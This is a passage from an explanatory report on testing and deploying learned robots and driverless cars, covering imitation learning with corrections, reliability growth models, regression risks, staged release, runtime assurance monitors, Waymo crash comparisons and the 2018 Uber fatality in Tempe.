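If *u* is 1, a 1,000-step run with an error rate of one in 10,000 steps has a total cost at most 0.1 higher than the expert's run, compared with 100 under the earlier limit.

The size of *u* depends on whether the expert could recover from the mistake. A driver can steer a car back to the middle of its lane within a few steps, so *u* is small. An expert can do nothing once a drone has hit a power line, so *u* may be as large as *T*, and the limit goes back to *εT²*. The theorem's guarantee is therefore weakest for mistakes that the expert cannot correct, which matter most for safety.

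DAgger's own guarantee further requires at least one policy of the chosen type to imitate the expert well in all the situations collected, because *ε* is the error of the best such policy. The measure of error must also be strongly convex, which roughly means that it has a single, well-defined minimum. Simple controllers can meet this condition, but neural networks trained in the usual way do not. The guarantee covers at least one version in the series, but not necessarily the last, so step 4 includes separate tests.

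The guarantee also requires many rounds. With only a few runs in each, the number grows with *u*²*T*², which is around a million for a run of 1,000 steps with *u* equal to 1. Ross and colleagues got good results with 20 rounds in their experiments. The theorem helps explain why corrections work, but engineers cannot use it to certify a particular robot after a realistic number of rounds.

In one of those experiments, a program learned to steer a video-game kart on a track floating in space. It collected about 1,000 examples per lap. Behaviour cloning did not improve with more laps, because the expert's laps were much alike. With DAgger, the kart almost never fell off after five rounds of training, and never after fifteen. In a second game, the program often got stuck against obstacles because the expert always jumped well before reaching them. It learned to free itself only after receiving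 corrections for that situation.

When the kart fell off the track, the game put it back in the middle, so mistakes did little harm. On a real road, the same method would require the car to make mistakes near other people. Ross and colleagues let the expert control some of the steps in early rounds, mainly because a poor first policy wastes data on situations that a better one will never reach. A safety driver would have a stronger reason to take control, because the car's mistakes could injure someone.

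### Whether corrections are always needed

*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) challenges the idea that plain imitation is bound to do worse. It changes how behaviour cloning measures error, so that a policy is penalised more the less probability it gives to the expert's action. If the expert always acts the same way in the same situation, and the chosen type of policy can represent the expert exactly, the learner's shortfall against the expert grows only in proportion to the length of the run, *T*. Corrections cannot improve on this without further assumptions about the policies. In tests on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the gap between learner and expert did not grow with the length of the run.

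Real robots may not meet these conditions. A human expert does not always respond the same way, and may use information that the robot's sensors do not capture. Foster and colleagues expect corrections to bring practical benefits that current theory is too coarse to explain.

Continuous actions also make the problem worse. A robot's motors can apply any force within a range, unlike a game controller with a few buttons. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) shows that a simple policy's errors can grow exponentially with the length of the run, even if the machine is stable and the expert acts smoothly. For example, if each step makes an error 10% larger, an error of one millimetre becomes almost 14 metres after 100 steps. If the machine may be unstable, no method that learns only from recorded demonstrations can rule out exponential growth.

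These results cover the worst machines in a class, and the simulated walker shows that errors do not always grow this way. The results still give makers of drones and legged robots, which crash or fall over if nothing corrects them, a good reason to collect more than clean demonstrations. One option is to collect corrections. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) studies two others: having the robot commit to short sequences of actions, and collecting demonstrations that explore more situations.

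The choice between corrections and demonstrations may depend on how much effort each takes. *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning* (2024) finds that learning from corrections needs far fewer examples than behaviour cloning if the expert can recover easily from mistakes. In simulated control tasks, corrections also gave better results for the same total effort, provided that a correction did not take much more effort than an ordinary demonstration.

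### Robots retrained on their own experience

In 2025, Luo, Xu and colleagues published HIL-SERL in *Science Robotics*, a method in which a real robot practises by trial and error while a person steps in to correct it. They tested it on tasks that included inserting computer parts, assembling furniture and tasks that required two arms. Most took one to two and a half hours of practice, after which the robots succeeded almost every time. Their average success rate was about twice that of policies trained by imitation.

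Later in 2025 the company Physical Intelligence reported on *π\*0.6*, a policy trained on demonstrations, the robot's own attempts and corrections from people who took over during those attempts. Robots used it to make espresso, fold laundry and assemble boxes. On some of the hardest tasks, retraining roughly halved the failure rate and more than doubled the number of tasks finished per hour. One robot made coffee for 13 hours, and another folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for over two hours. The company tested its own product, and the long demonstrations were not controlled comparisons, but the robots did useful work for realistic lengths of time.

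Grannen and colleagues put a robot called Scanford to work in a university library for two weeks in 2025. It photographed 2,103 shelves and used a vision-language model to identify the books. The library's catalogue provided the correct answers, so nobody had to label the pictures by hand. Retraining the model raised the share of books it identified correctly from 32% to about 72%. Few workplaces have a comparable catalogue, and the robot's mistakes in the library were not dangerous.

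In *SOP* (2026), a fleet of robots sent recordings of their work and of human interventions to a central computer, which returned improved versions of one shared policy. The tasks included folding cloth, assembling boxes and restocking groceries. The policy improved within hours, and faster with more robots.

These results support the claim that experience in use can quickly repair common failures. They are much weaker evidence about rare and dangerous failures, because the studies mainly measured success at the task. If each round of retraining halved the failure rate, a robot that fails once in 10 attempts would need about ten rounds to reach one failure in 10,000. By the last rounds, the robot would have to make thousands of attempts for each failure it could learn from.

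### Measuring improvement over time

Developers can track this progress with a reliability growth curve. The Department of Defense guidebook recommends plotting major failures, minor failures, losses of control and incorrect decisions over time, then fitting a statistical model to predict when the machine will be good enough. It leaves the choice of model to the testers.

A common choice goes back to James Duane, an engineer at General Electric. In the early 1960s he noticed that the cumulative failures of several kinds of equipment followed a simple curve while engineers were repairing the faults they found. In the 1970s Larry Crow, who worked for the US Army, turned this observation into a statistical model. The expected number of failures in the first *t* hours is

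*N*(*t*) = *λt*^*β*.

Here *λ* sets the scale and *β* measures the trend. Failures keep arriving at the same rate if *β* is 1, become less frequent if it is below 1, and become more frequent if it is above 1.

Suppose a drone has 20 failures in its first 100 hours and *β* is 0.6. By 1,000 hours, the expected total is

20 × 10^0.6 ≈ 80.

The failure rate at any moment is the slope of the curve, *λβt*^(*β* − 1). The mean time between failures is one divided by this rate, which simplifies to *t*/(*βN*(*t*)). At 100 hours it is

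100/(0.6 × 20) ≈ 8.3 hours,

and at 1,000 hours it is

1,000/(0.6 × 80) ≈ 21 hours.

Dividing 1,000 hours by 80 failures would give only 12.5 hours, because that average includes the early failures that engineers have since repaired.

Each tenfold increase in flying time multiplies the mean time between failures by about 2.5. To reach 100 hours between failures, the programme would need roughly 50,000 hours of flying and would record about 830 failures. A developer who cannot afford that much flying has to redesign the drone or find its faults more cheaply.

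Twenty failures are also too few to estimate *β* well. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.37 to 0.89. After 1,000 hours of flying, the drone would average 59 hours between failures at the lower value and only 7 at the higher. In 2015 a National Research Council panel advised the Pentagon against using such models to predict far into the future without evidence that the predictions hold.

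The guidebook cautions that most growth models ignore changes in the environment, and that simple ones may not suit complex systems. This is a problem for its own test cycle, which deliberately moves the machine into harder conditions, where failures will become more frequent even if every repair worked. A developer can also make the curve look better by flying in easy conditions. If the drone in the example moved to a place where it failed half as often, the mean time between failures would rise from 21 to 42 hours without any repairs. Plotting a separate curve for each kind of condition avoids confusing changes in conditions with the effects of repairs, but each curve is then based on fewer failures.

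### When a repair breaks something else

The failure rate keeps falling only if repairs remove more failures than they add. This is not guaranteed even for conventional software. In 2011 Yin and colleagues examined repairs to released versions of four large operating systems and found that about 15% to 24% of the sampled repairs were faulty and had affected users.

Retraining a neural network to correct one skill can also damage another, because the same numbers inside the network support many skills. In 1989 McCloskey and Cohen trained a small network on sums that add one, then on sums that add two. As it learned the new sums, it lost most of the old ones. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting.

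The guidebook describes the same danger in machines that use online learning, where everyday experience can make a machine forget what it learned about rare but important situations. In its example, a vehicle that got stuck on fallen branches learns to avoid brown surfaces, which might keep it off good ground elsewhere. Banning online learning would not remove the danger, because ordinary retraining between versions can also cause forgetting.

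An average score may hide new errors introduced by retraining. Suppose the old version of a detector was right on 9,000 of 10,000 test scenes and the new one is right on 9,200. The new version might have corrected 500 of the old errors and made 300 new ones. Yan and colleagues (2021), who studied the problem in image recognition, call these new errors "negative flips".

A bad update can undo much of a programme's progress. The drone averages 21 hours between failures after 1,000 hours of flying. Suppose an update removes a fault that caused one failure every 50 hours but damages a skill, which adds one failure every 20 hours. The average falls to about 13 hours, the level the drone had reached after about 300 hours of flying.

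Repairs can also create new emergent behaviour. Waymo said its first fix for the honking in its San Francisco parking lot led to a jam in the street. The cars obeyed the new rule, but it changed how they interacted.

An update reaches many machines at once. On 23 October 2021 Tesla released version 10.3 of its driver-assistance software to customers who were testing it. In some cars, two onboard chips failed to communicate properly, which led to false collision warnings and could cause sudden braking. Tesla withdrew the version within a day or so and released a corrected one on 25 October. It recalled 11,704 cars and said it knew of no crashes or injuries.

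A large fleet reveals a new fault sooner. If a fault causes one failure in 1,000 hours, a single robot that works eight hours a day will show it after about four months on average. Five hundred such robots will have about four failures on the first day. The developer learns of the fault almost immediately, but the failures may already have endangered several people.

### Regression suites, frozen versions and isolated code

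The usual defence is a regression suite, a collection of earlier tests that each new version has to pass. It works well for known faults, since every field failure can become a permanent test, but less well for new ones. If an update introduces a fault that appears in one situation in 5,000, a suite of 1,000 randomly chosen situations has only an 18% chance of revealing it.

Learned policies also have to be tested many times because they sometimes fail by chance. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the success rate from 95% to 85%, engineers have to run each version about 140 times. Hickok's comparison of robot arms used 45 real runs per policy. At 140 runs per skill, a robot with 50 skills would need about 7,000 runs for every new version, which is practical in simulation but seldom on real hardware. If developers use the same test suite for years, they will tend to select versions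 that do well on those tests.

Engineers can reduce forgetting during training by mixing old examples with new ones, as DAgger does. Rolnick and colleagues tested this in 2019 on programs that learned a series of video games, and found that training on an equal mixture of old and new experience prevented most of the forgetting. The result is encouraging, but mistakes in a game are easy to count, and robot developers can replay only the situations they kept.

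A frozen version stops learning after its initial training. Each machine runs the same fixed software while engineers retrain a copy in the laboratory and test it before release. The test results therefore apply to the software people encounter, and the developer can return to the previous version if an update goes wrong. However, freezing leaves known faults in place until the next release, and it does not prevent wear or changes in the surroundings.

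A developer can also freeze most of a policy and train a small addition to it. In *Compliant Residual DAgger* (2025), people gently pushed a robot arm as it worked, and a second policy learned to correct the first policy's movements in a similar way. This improved the original success rate by over 50% on book flipping and belt assembly, and outperformed both retraining the whole policy and fine-tuning it on the new data. The original skills stay available if the addition fails, but the two parts can interact badly, so engineers have to test them together.

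Isolating code applies the same idea to the whole machine. The guidebook advises developers to separate safety-critical software, such as flight control, from everything else, and to build the two on separate development platforms. They can then test changes to the critical part thoroughly and the rest more briefly. The guidebook lists faster releases, lower costs and fewer failures that spread from one component to another as expected benefits, but it offers no measurements of them. The separation takes time and money to set up and needs a modular design from the start.

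Isolation can stop a fault in one program from corrupting another program's memory, but both programs still control the same machine. A developer might class a delivery robot's route planner as noncritical and test its update only briefly. The new planner could then choose a steep, wet street where the brakes can't hold the robot, even though they were thoroughly tested and haven't changed.

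## Staged release and limits on the machine during trials

Even with regression tests and isolated code, each new version still has some faults. Developers therefore release it in stages, so that few people are near the machine while those faults are unknown. They also fit the machine with limits that its learned components cannot override.

### Widening exposure in steps

Makers of self-driving cars test in simulation, then on closed private tracks, and go on to public roads only after adequate testing in both, according to *Mind the Gap!* (2021). They can divide the public stage further, starting with supervised use. They then remove the supervisor in narrow operating conditions before adding places, weather, speed and vehicles. Robotaxi firms follow a similar order. A plan for a delivery robot might look like this:

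| Step | What the developer measures | Who decides to go on | What forces a retreat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed yard | Stopping distance, losses of control | Test engineers | Any movement they cannot explain |
| Pavement, with a supervisor walking alongside | Takeovers and near misses per 100 hours | A safety officer outside the development team | A collision, or a takeover with no known cause |
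| Alone, on dry pavements in daylight | Emergency stops, blocked paths, complaints | A safety board, with the city's permission | An injury, or a failed emergency stop |
| More streets, rain, darkness, higher speed | The same, counted separately for each new condition | The board, one condition at a time | A failure rate above the limit in any condition |
| More robots | Jams and failures when robots meet | The board and the city | A kind of failure that no earlier step showed |

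Changing one condition at a time makes failures easier to explain. If testers add forty robots in the same week that they start running trials in rain, and failures rise, they cannot tell which change was responsible.

Someone who has not promised customers a launch date should decide whether to go on. The Department of Defense guidebook recommends task-based certification, in which a machine is given permission for specific tasks step by step, much as human operators gain certificates during training. A drone might have permission to patrol a fence but not to fly over a crowd. The guidebook does not cover organisational roles, so each programme still has to decide who grants permission and who can withdraw it.

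A retreat is easier to order if the board has set the trigger in advance. Suppose it accepts at most one dangerous failure in 1,000 hours, and the robots have two in their first 200 hours of rain. If their true rate were exactly at the limit, the chance of two or more would be

1 − e^(−0.2)(1 + 0.2) ≈ 1.8%,

so the board has good reason to take them out of the rain. A single failure would be weaker evidence, because robots at the limit have an 18% chance of at least one in 200 hours. A serious injury can justify a retreat whatever the statistics.

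The guidebook also encourages early experiments that explore what a machine can do, with criteria that may change as the testers learn. This approach suits trials in the closed yard. But when the board is deciding whether to let robots out among the public, changing the criteria after seeing the results could allow a bad robot to pass after it had failed.

### How far a hidden fault can spread

The size of each step determines how much harm a fault can do before engineers repair it. Suppose the robot has a hidden fault that occurs on average once in 5,000 operating hours. Ten robots working eight hours a day complete 80 hours a day, so they meet the fault about every 62 days. In a 60-day pilot they work 4,800 hours, and the chance that they meet it at least once is

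1 − e^(−4,800/5,000) ≈ 62%.

The pilot therefore has a 38% chance of ending without the fault appearing. If the developer then releases a thousand robots, they will together work 8,000 hours a day, and the fault will occur 1.6 times a day on average. If engineers need two weeks to repair it, the fault will occur about 22 times before they finish.

A longer pilot would help, but ten robots would need about 187 days to have a 95% chance of encountering the fault. An intermediate step with fifty robots would have a 99% chance of encountering it within 60 days, and those robots would encounter it only about once during the two weeks needed to fix it.

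Withdrawing robots quickly also limits the harm. If the developer withdraws all but ten of the thousand robots within a day of the first failure, the expected number of further failures before the repair falls from 22 to about two. This works only if someone recognises the first failure and has the authority to withdraw 990 robots that are mostly working well.

These figures assume that each robot meets the fault independently. Behaviour that depends on density grows faster with the number of robots. Ten robots form 45 pairs and a thousand form 499,500, so a hundredfold increase in robots produces about 11,100 times as many pairs.

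Suppose every pair of robots in a district passes once a day, and once in 100,000 meetings the two block each other in front of a wheelchair ramp. A 60-day pilot with ten robots would produce 2,700 meetings and have less than a 3% chance of showing the problem. A thousand robots in the same district would block a ramp about five times a day. Waymo's honking cars are a real example of behaviour that depended on crowding.

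The developer can increase the number of robots without increasing crowding. A hundred districts with ten robots each contain a thousand robots but only 4,500 neighbouring pairs, so the developer can find ordinary faults first and increase crowding in a later step. If the ten pilot robots work on one block, where each pair passes 20 times a day, the chance that the blocked ramp occurs within 60 days rises to 42%.

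A trial with ten robots cannot produce a jam that takes forty to form. The guidebook describes a method called live, virtual and constructive testing, which mixes real machines with simulated ones. Ten real robots could share a map with 990 simulated ones and yield to them as they would to real robots. Whether a jam appears then depends on how well the simulated robots and pedestrians match real ones.

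### What silent systems, supervisors and stand-ins hide

Developers use several methods to gain experience before they trust a machine alone, and each method keeps some faults out of sight.

In silent running, or shadow mode, a person drives while the software receives the real sensor data and works out what it would do. The software can't control the steering or brakes, so the method can cover a great many miles without adding risk. Engineers look for moments when the software's plan differs from the person's driving, as *A Needle in a Haystack* (2021) explains. *An Overview about Emerging Technologies of Autonomous Driving* (2023) credits Tesla with first proposing the method on mass-produced cars, as a way to select useful data.

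However, a silent system's decisions don't affect where the car goes. Suppose the software would let the car drift to the right at 20 centimetres a second. If engineers compare the software's course with the driver's every tenth of a second, they find a difference of only two centimetres each time, because the driver has kept the car in the middle of the lane and the software starts again from there. With the software in control, the car would be two metres off course after ten seconds. Silent running therefore conceals the same drift that affects robots trained by imitation.

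Practitioners quoted in *Advancing Autonomous Driving System Testing* (2025) complain that in tests without feedback, an error in perception cannot carry through to later stages. One remedy is to continue the scene in simulation from the point where the software and the driver disagree. This brings back the reality gap, because the simulator can only estimate how other drivers would have responded. The disagreement also doesn't show whether the software or the driver was right.

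*EDGAR*, a research car described in a 2023 paper of the same name, can move from a measurement mode, in which the sensors and computers run with no electronic connection to the controls, to an autonomous mode, in which the software drives and a safety driver can override it. On public roads, the software must stay within limits on speed, acceleration, braking and steering rate. Engineers lift the limits on acceleration, braking and cornering only in test areas, where the car can reach 130 kilometres per hour. The limits protect the public, but road trials under them cannot test how the software would handle an emergency that calls for harder braking than they allow.

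A supervisor can hide faults by taking over early. If a supervisor takes over four out of five times that the delivery robot's hidden fault is about to appear, perhaps because the pavement looks awkward, the chance that the 60-day pilot reveals the fault falls from 62% to about 17%, unless engineers investigate every takeover. Pedestrians may also give a robot more room when a person in a bright jacket is walking beside it. A low failure count in a pilot may therefore be due to the supervisor, and the developer can't tell how much until the robot operates without one.

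Surrogate platforms stand in for the machine that will eventually carry the software. For aircraft, the guidebook suggests moving from simulated physics to a small uncrewed aircraft such as the TigerShark, then to the X-62A, a modified F-16 fighter, and finally to the operational aircraft. Even a foam hobby aircraft can supply the software with flight data, and a crash costs little.

The guidebook warns that a surrogate may differ too much from the final platform for the results to carry over. If the small surrogate aircraft starts to turn a fifth of a second after a command and the final one takes a second, software designed for a quick response may keep adding commands and turn too far. The guidebook considers it an advantage that engineers can test the software separately from its final platform. However, such tests can miss emergent behaviour because they leave out interactions between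 the software and the hardware it will control.

### How runtime assurance works

Once the supervisor has gone, something else has to stop the machine when it is about to do harm. Runtime assurance uses an independent monitor that can override the learned components. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) notes that the method needs a backup and a condition for switching to it, not just an alarm.

The best-known design is Simplex. A learned controller proposes each action, and a monitor leaves it in control only while that keeps the system within the safety conditions. Otherwise control passes to a simpler controller that engineers have verified, as *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes.

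Suppose the delivery robot must never roll off the kerb into the road, and its backup controller only brakes. At 1.5 metres per second, with a delay of 0.2 seconds and braking of 1 metre per second squared, the stopping-distance formula gives about 1.43 metres. The monitor therefore has to hand control to the backup while the robot is at least 1.43 metres from the edge.

A robot that is one metre away at the same speed has not yet broken the rule, but nothing can prevent it from doing so. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes the states that obey a rule from the smaller set of states from which the machine can continue to obey it. The monitor has to keep the machine in the smaller set.

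Engineers can work out that set in advance, as in the kerb example. For complicated machines this may be impractical, so the monitor simulates the backup manoeuvre from the machine's current position many times a second. It hands control to the backup before it is too late for the manoeuvre to end somewhere safe. A ground vehicle is usually safe once it has stopped. A fixed-wing aircraft cannot stop, so it may circle clear of obstacles, while a spacecraft may use an orbit that stays away from its neighbours. Longer simulated manoeuvres are more sensitive to noise and to errors in the model.

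Engineers also have to decide when to return control to the learned controller. If it regains control as soon as the robot is back within the limit, it may speed up again at once, and the robot will lurch towards the kerb, stopping repeatedly. A latched design keeps the backup in control until the robot meets a separate condition, such as standing still with a new route planned. Another design avoids the abrupt switch by changing each command only as much as needed to keep the robot safe.

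The method already protects human pilots. F-16 fighters carry a system called Auto GCAS, which predicts whether a standard recovery manoeuvre would still clear the ground. In May 2016 a student pilot over Arizona passed out in a hard turn, and the aircraft dived from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The system rolled the wings level, pulled up and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

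### What engineers can prove

The proof has two steps. Engineers first show that the backup controller, started anywhere in the safe set, keeps the machine inside it. They then show that the monitor always switches to the backup controller before the machine reaches the edge of the set. A machine that starts inside the set will therefore stay inside, whatever commands the learned controller outputs.

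This independence from the learned controller is the most valuable feature for iterative development. Unlike most field evidence, the proof that the robot will not roll off the kerb still holds after the developer retrains or replaces the controller.

*Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (2026), a draft, says that nobody had stated precisely when this independence holds, and that a widely used way of certifying such systems breaks it. This could happen if engineers use situations that the old controller reached to estimate how often the monitor fails, because a retrained controller may take the robot into different ones.

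The word "guarantee" also covers claims of different strength. *Towards Safe World Models* separates formal guarantees about a simplified model, guarantees that hold as long as disturbances stay below a stated size, and results measured on hardware. The braking calculation is the first kind if it assumes one fixed braking rate. It becomes the second kind if it allows for any rate between 0.5 and 1 metre per second squared, but the robot then has to start braking 2.55 metres from the kerb instead of 1.43.

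Even a sound proof covers only the rule that engineers wrote down. For example, a robot proven never to enter the road can still knock someone over on the pavement.

### Where the protection fails

The safety limit itself may be wrong. The guidebook says that defining the safety boundary and checking it in real time is a significant challenge, since many quantities can matter at once. The drone boat that capsized its towboat was following a separation rule that was sensible in open water, and a monitor enforcing the same rule would have driven the drone boat away from the towboat just as hard.

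Faulty sensing can also make the monitor fail. If Auto GCAS acted on data from a failed navigation unit, it might roll an F-16 upside down and pull towards the ground. It therefore does not act when a supporting system has failed, which leaves the pilot without its protection.

A learned controller and its safety monitor can fail together if they share a sensor, even when each looks reliable. Suppose the controller creates an emergency once in 500 hours and the monitor misses one emergency in 1,000. If the two fail independently, the monitor misses an emergency once in 500,000 hours. But if one emergency in ten arises because a dirty camera misleads both of them, it misses one about every 5,000 hours. Giving the monitor its own sensor would help more than refining its software.

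Sometimes there is no safe state to fall back to. A delivery robot is still in danger if its backup controller stops it halfway across a road or on a railway crossing. Even if each robot stops somewhere safe, a hundred of them stopping on one street may block an ambulance. A proof about one robot does not rule this out, because the blockage is an emergent property of the fleet.

False alarms cause failure more slowly, because people switch off protection that interrupts them. One pilot told researchers that a single needless recovery would probably lead pilots to turn Auto GCAS off. Its designers therefore ranked preventing collisions third among their requirements, after doing no harm and not interfering with the pilot. They asked pilots to fly towards the ground and pull up when they felt they had to, and used the results to time the automatic recovery. An intervention counted as acceptable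 if it began less than 1.5 seconds before it would have been too late to avoid a crash.

Needless stops make a driverless machine less useful, even with nobody aboard. A simple monitor is the easiest to verify, but it may stop the machine needlessly because it cannot tell a plastic bag from a child. Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Synergistic Simplex*, call the limited performance of such monitors a major bottleneck. They propose letting the monitor use the learned components' output, which designers normally forbid, and derive conditions under which the safety guarantee still holds. The developer must then show that a particular machine meets those conditions, which gives up some of the simplicity that made the monitor easy to verify.

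### Testing near the edge

Runtime assurance can protect people during a trial and may also let developers learn more from it. Hobbs, Bissonnette and colleagues (2026), in *A Practical Framework for Incremental Testing and Technology Maturation of Spacecraft Autonomy*, make this case for spacecraft. They describe a "trust gap" in which operators do not trust autonomous systems that have had little testing, and allow little testing of systems they do not trust.

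The framework moves from simple simulations to detailed ones, then to the flight processor, to real sensors and actuators, and finally into orbit. Before the flight, engineers can also use robots that imitate a spacecraft's motion. If one metre in the laboratory represents a kilometre in space, a one-centimetre error in a robot arm's position represents a ten-metre error in orbit. Such errors test how well the software copes with noise. At every stage the software's commands affect what it senses next, which avoids the main weakness of silent running.

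During flight, a "watchdog" predicts when the learned controller is about to perform badly, and "guardrails", another name for runtime assurance, override it. Hobbs and colleagues argue that these protections make it safe to test near a system's operating limits, where they expect to collect the most valuable data. This agrees with the calculation that engineers learn most from a test when failure is about as likely as success. Guardrails also save time, because they can adjust an unsafe command and let the test continue. Without them, operators might have to end a test they had waited weeks to run.

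A weakness of this argument is that errors in the limit or the sensors matter most near the limit, where there is little room to absorb them. A guardrail also intervenes before the controller has failed, so it can mask faults much as a supervisor does. Engineers need to record each intervention as a possible failure of the learned controller, along with the command the controller would have sent.

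The case study tests the framework on a small satellite. A neural network had to point a sensor in a chosen direction while keeping it at least 45 degrees from the Sun. The team ran thousands of simple simulations, ten tests on the flight processor and eight with the hardware that controls the satellite's orientation. The processor tests exposed an error in the calculation of pointing commands and showed that the network was sending commands too often for the satellite to settle between manoeuvres. In orbit the satellite avoided the Sun and behaved much as the ground tests predicted.

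The team made that comparison after the flight, using the satellite's actual starting conditions. It shows that the simulators were accurate, but an advance forecast would have been less exact. The watchdog's prediction began to worsen at about 900 seconds, nearly six minutes before avoiding the Sun caused the satellite to miss its pointing requirement. The result is promising, but it comes from one flight in conditions similar to the simulated ones.

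Hobbs and colleagues leave reporting on the guardrails' performance to a later paper, so the flight does not show that guardrails make it safe to test near the limits of safe operation. Controlling a satellite's orientation is also one of the less dangerous tasks to test, since a mistake is more likely to interrupt power or communications than to cause a collision. The framework does not cover networks that keep learning in orbit. With such networks, engineers would have less chance to test each change before the satellite used it, and safety would depend heavily on the watchdog and guardrails.

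## Driverless cars in public service

Robotaxis, driverless cars that carry paying passengers, have produced far more field data than a fleet of test robots or a single satellite flight. Most of the US data come from Waymo.

### How Waymo removed the driver

Waymo removed the safety driver and opened its cars to the public in separate steps. It tried most of these steps first in the suburbs of Phoenix, where the streets are wide and rain is rare.

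| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 2009 | Google starts the project that becomes Waymo and tests cars with safety drivers |
| April 2017 | Selected residents near Phoenix take rides, with a safety driver |
| November 2017 | Some cars near Phoenix drive with nobody behind the wheel |
| December 2018 | Paid rides begin near Phoenix, mostly with a safety driver |
| October 2020 | Anyone in the Phoenix service area can order a driverless car |
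| 2022 to 2024 | Driverless cars enter San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin |
| November 2025 | Passengers can ride on freeways in the Bay Area, Los Angeles and Phoenix |

Shortly after opening the Phoenix service in 2020, Waymo published its record there. The cars had driven 6.1 million miles with safety drivers in 2019, but only about 65,000 miles without them. Waymo counted 47 contacts with other road users or objects, 29 of them in simulation. For those 29, a safety driver had taken over, and engineers simulated what the car would have done alone. These simulations reveal some faults that the safety driver's intervention would have hidden, but they are only as reliable as the simulator. At the human rate, about 0.05 reported injuries would be expected in 65,000 miles, so Waymo's case for launching rested almost entirely on supervised driving and simulation.

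Waymo's driverless total was 7.1 million miles in October 2023. CleanTechnica's *Waymo Safety Hub Update Features Data From 127 Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2025) gives a total of 127 million for September 2025. By June 2026 the total had reached 271.3 million, with more than half of those miles driven in the previous nine months. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026) reports that Waymo was operating in 15 metropolitan areas in November 2026.

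### Crash rates compared with human drivers

Waymo compares those 271.3 million miles with human driving in the same areas. It counts every crash involving one of its cars, regardless of fault. The ranges in the last column are calculated from the crash counts implied by Waymo's percentages, assuming the human rate is known exactly.

| Outcome | Waymo crashes | Expected at the human rate | Reduction | 95% range |
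|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79% to 85% |

The human rates come from police records of passenger cars on surface streets, and they vary widely by place. Human drivers have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix. Crowded districts have more crashes per mile, so Waymo weights the rates within each city by where its own cars drive.

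The company's researchers did this analysis and published the method in a peer-reviewed paper, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025). Anyone can download the crash list and mileage and repeat the calculation. In July 2026, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that insurers fund, published an outside check, *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). It examined about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024 and counted only crashes that an ordinary person would probably have reported to the police. It found 68% fewer crashes than for human drivers and 81% fewer injury crashes. The 68% figure is based on only 64 crashes, so chance alone gives it a margin of error from roughly 59% to 75%. The researchers also had to judge which crashes were reportable, which adds further uncertainty.

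Both analyses found reductions, but they differ over San Francisco. IIHS found a reduction of only 35% there, while Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes. The analyses cover different years and outcomes, and Waymo's weighting probably raises the human crash rate used for comparison, because its cars spend so much time in busy districts. The choice of benchmark therefore matters most in San Francisco, where driving is hardest.

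Critics object that the human average includes drunk and distracted drivers in old cars. Waymo replies that it is measuring the effect on roads as they are, and that nobody knows how many miles sober, attentive people drive. A study with the insurer Swiss Re, summarised in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), covered 25.3 million miles. Injury claims were 92% lower than for all drivers and 90% lower than for drivers of recent cars, so old cars explain little of the difference. The objection about drunk and distracted drivers remains unanswered.

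Other adjustments matter less than critics suggest. Waymo adjusts the human injury rate upward because an estimated 32% of injury crashes are never reported to the police. Without this correction, the reduction would still be about 74%. Waymo's cars are sometimes empty, so there are fewer people to hurt. But airbags deploy in empty cars too, and airbag crashes fell by about as much as injuries. The comparison does not adjust for time of day, and none of the cities has much snow.

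The evidence about the worst crashes is weaker because Waymo still cannot report deaths separately. The serious-injury figure depends on three crashes and on police reports that sometimes arrive late. Two more such crashes would still leave a 91% reduction, down from 95%.

Pooling data from many software versions is harder to defend. Waymo says that dividing the total by version would leave too little data for each. Most of the miles are recent, which helps, but an average over several years can hide a bad release that lasted eight weeks. The comparison also leaves out freeways and every traffic violation that ended without a crash. Those omissions cover most of the faults Waymo discovered in service.

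The types of crash give one hint about how Waymo's cars interact with human drivers. Waymo had 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections than expected for human drivers, but only 48% fewer rear-end injury crashes. Rear-end crashes make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes, compared with about a sixth of those expected for human drivers. The count does not separate crashes in which a Waymo car was hit from behind from those in which it hit the car ahead, so it cannot show whether cautious braking surprises the drivers behind.

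### The Uber death in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road outside a pedestrian crossing. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the collision from the car's logs and published its findings in 2019.

The car detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before the impact, when it was more than 100 metres away and could have stopped in less than half that distance. The software kept changing its classification of her between vehicle, unknown object and bicycle. Each time, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not calculate that she was steadily crossing the road. Its designers had not accounted for pedestrians outside crossings. With 1.2 seconds left, the software predicted a collision, but a feature meant to prevent needless emergency stops delayed braking for one second.

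Uber relied on the safety driver to intervene at such moments, but she was looking at a video on her phone. Uber had reduced the staff in each car from two to one a few months earlier, and it had switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking while its software was driving. The NTSB named the driver's inattention as the probable cause. It also blamed Uber's weak risk assessment, its poor supervision of drivers and its failure to guard against the complacency that reliable automation produces.

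A closed-track test with a dummy and a bicycle could have exposed the loss of tracking history and the braking delay. The case is therefore poor evidence that such faults show up only on public roads, but it does strongly support the view that a supervisor does not make an undertested machine safe. Uber removed the delay, made the software keep an object's position history when its label changed, turned the Volvo's own braking back on and put a second person back in the car. In a replay of the recorded sensor data, the new software braked more than four seconds before the impact. Uber resumed limited testing in December 2018 and sold the business two years later, without having used the repaired software in a driverless service.

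### The Cruise collision in San Francisco

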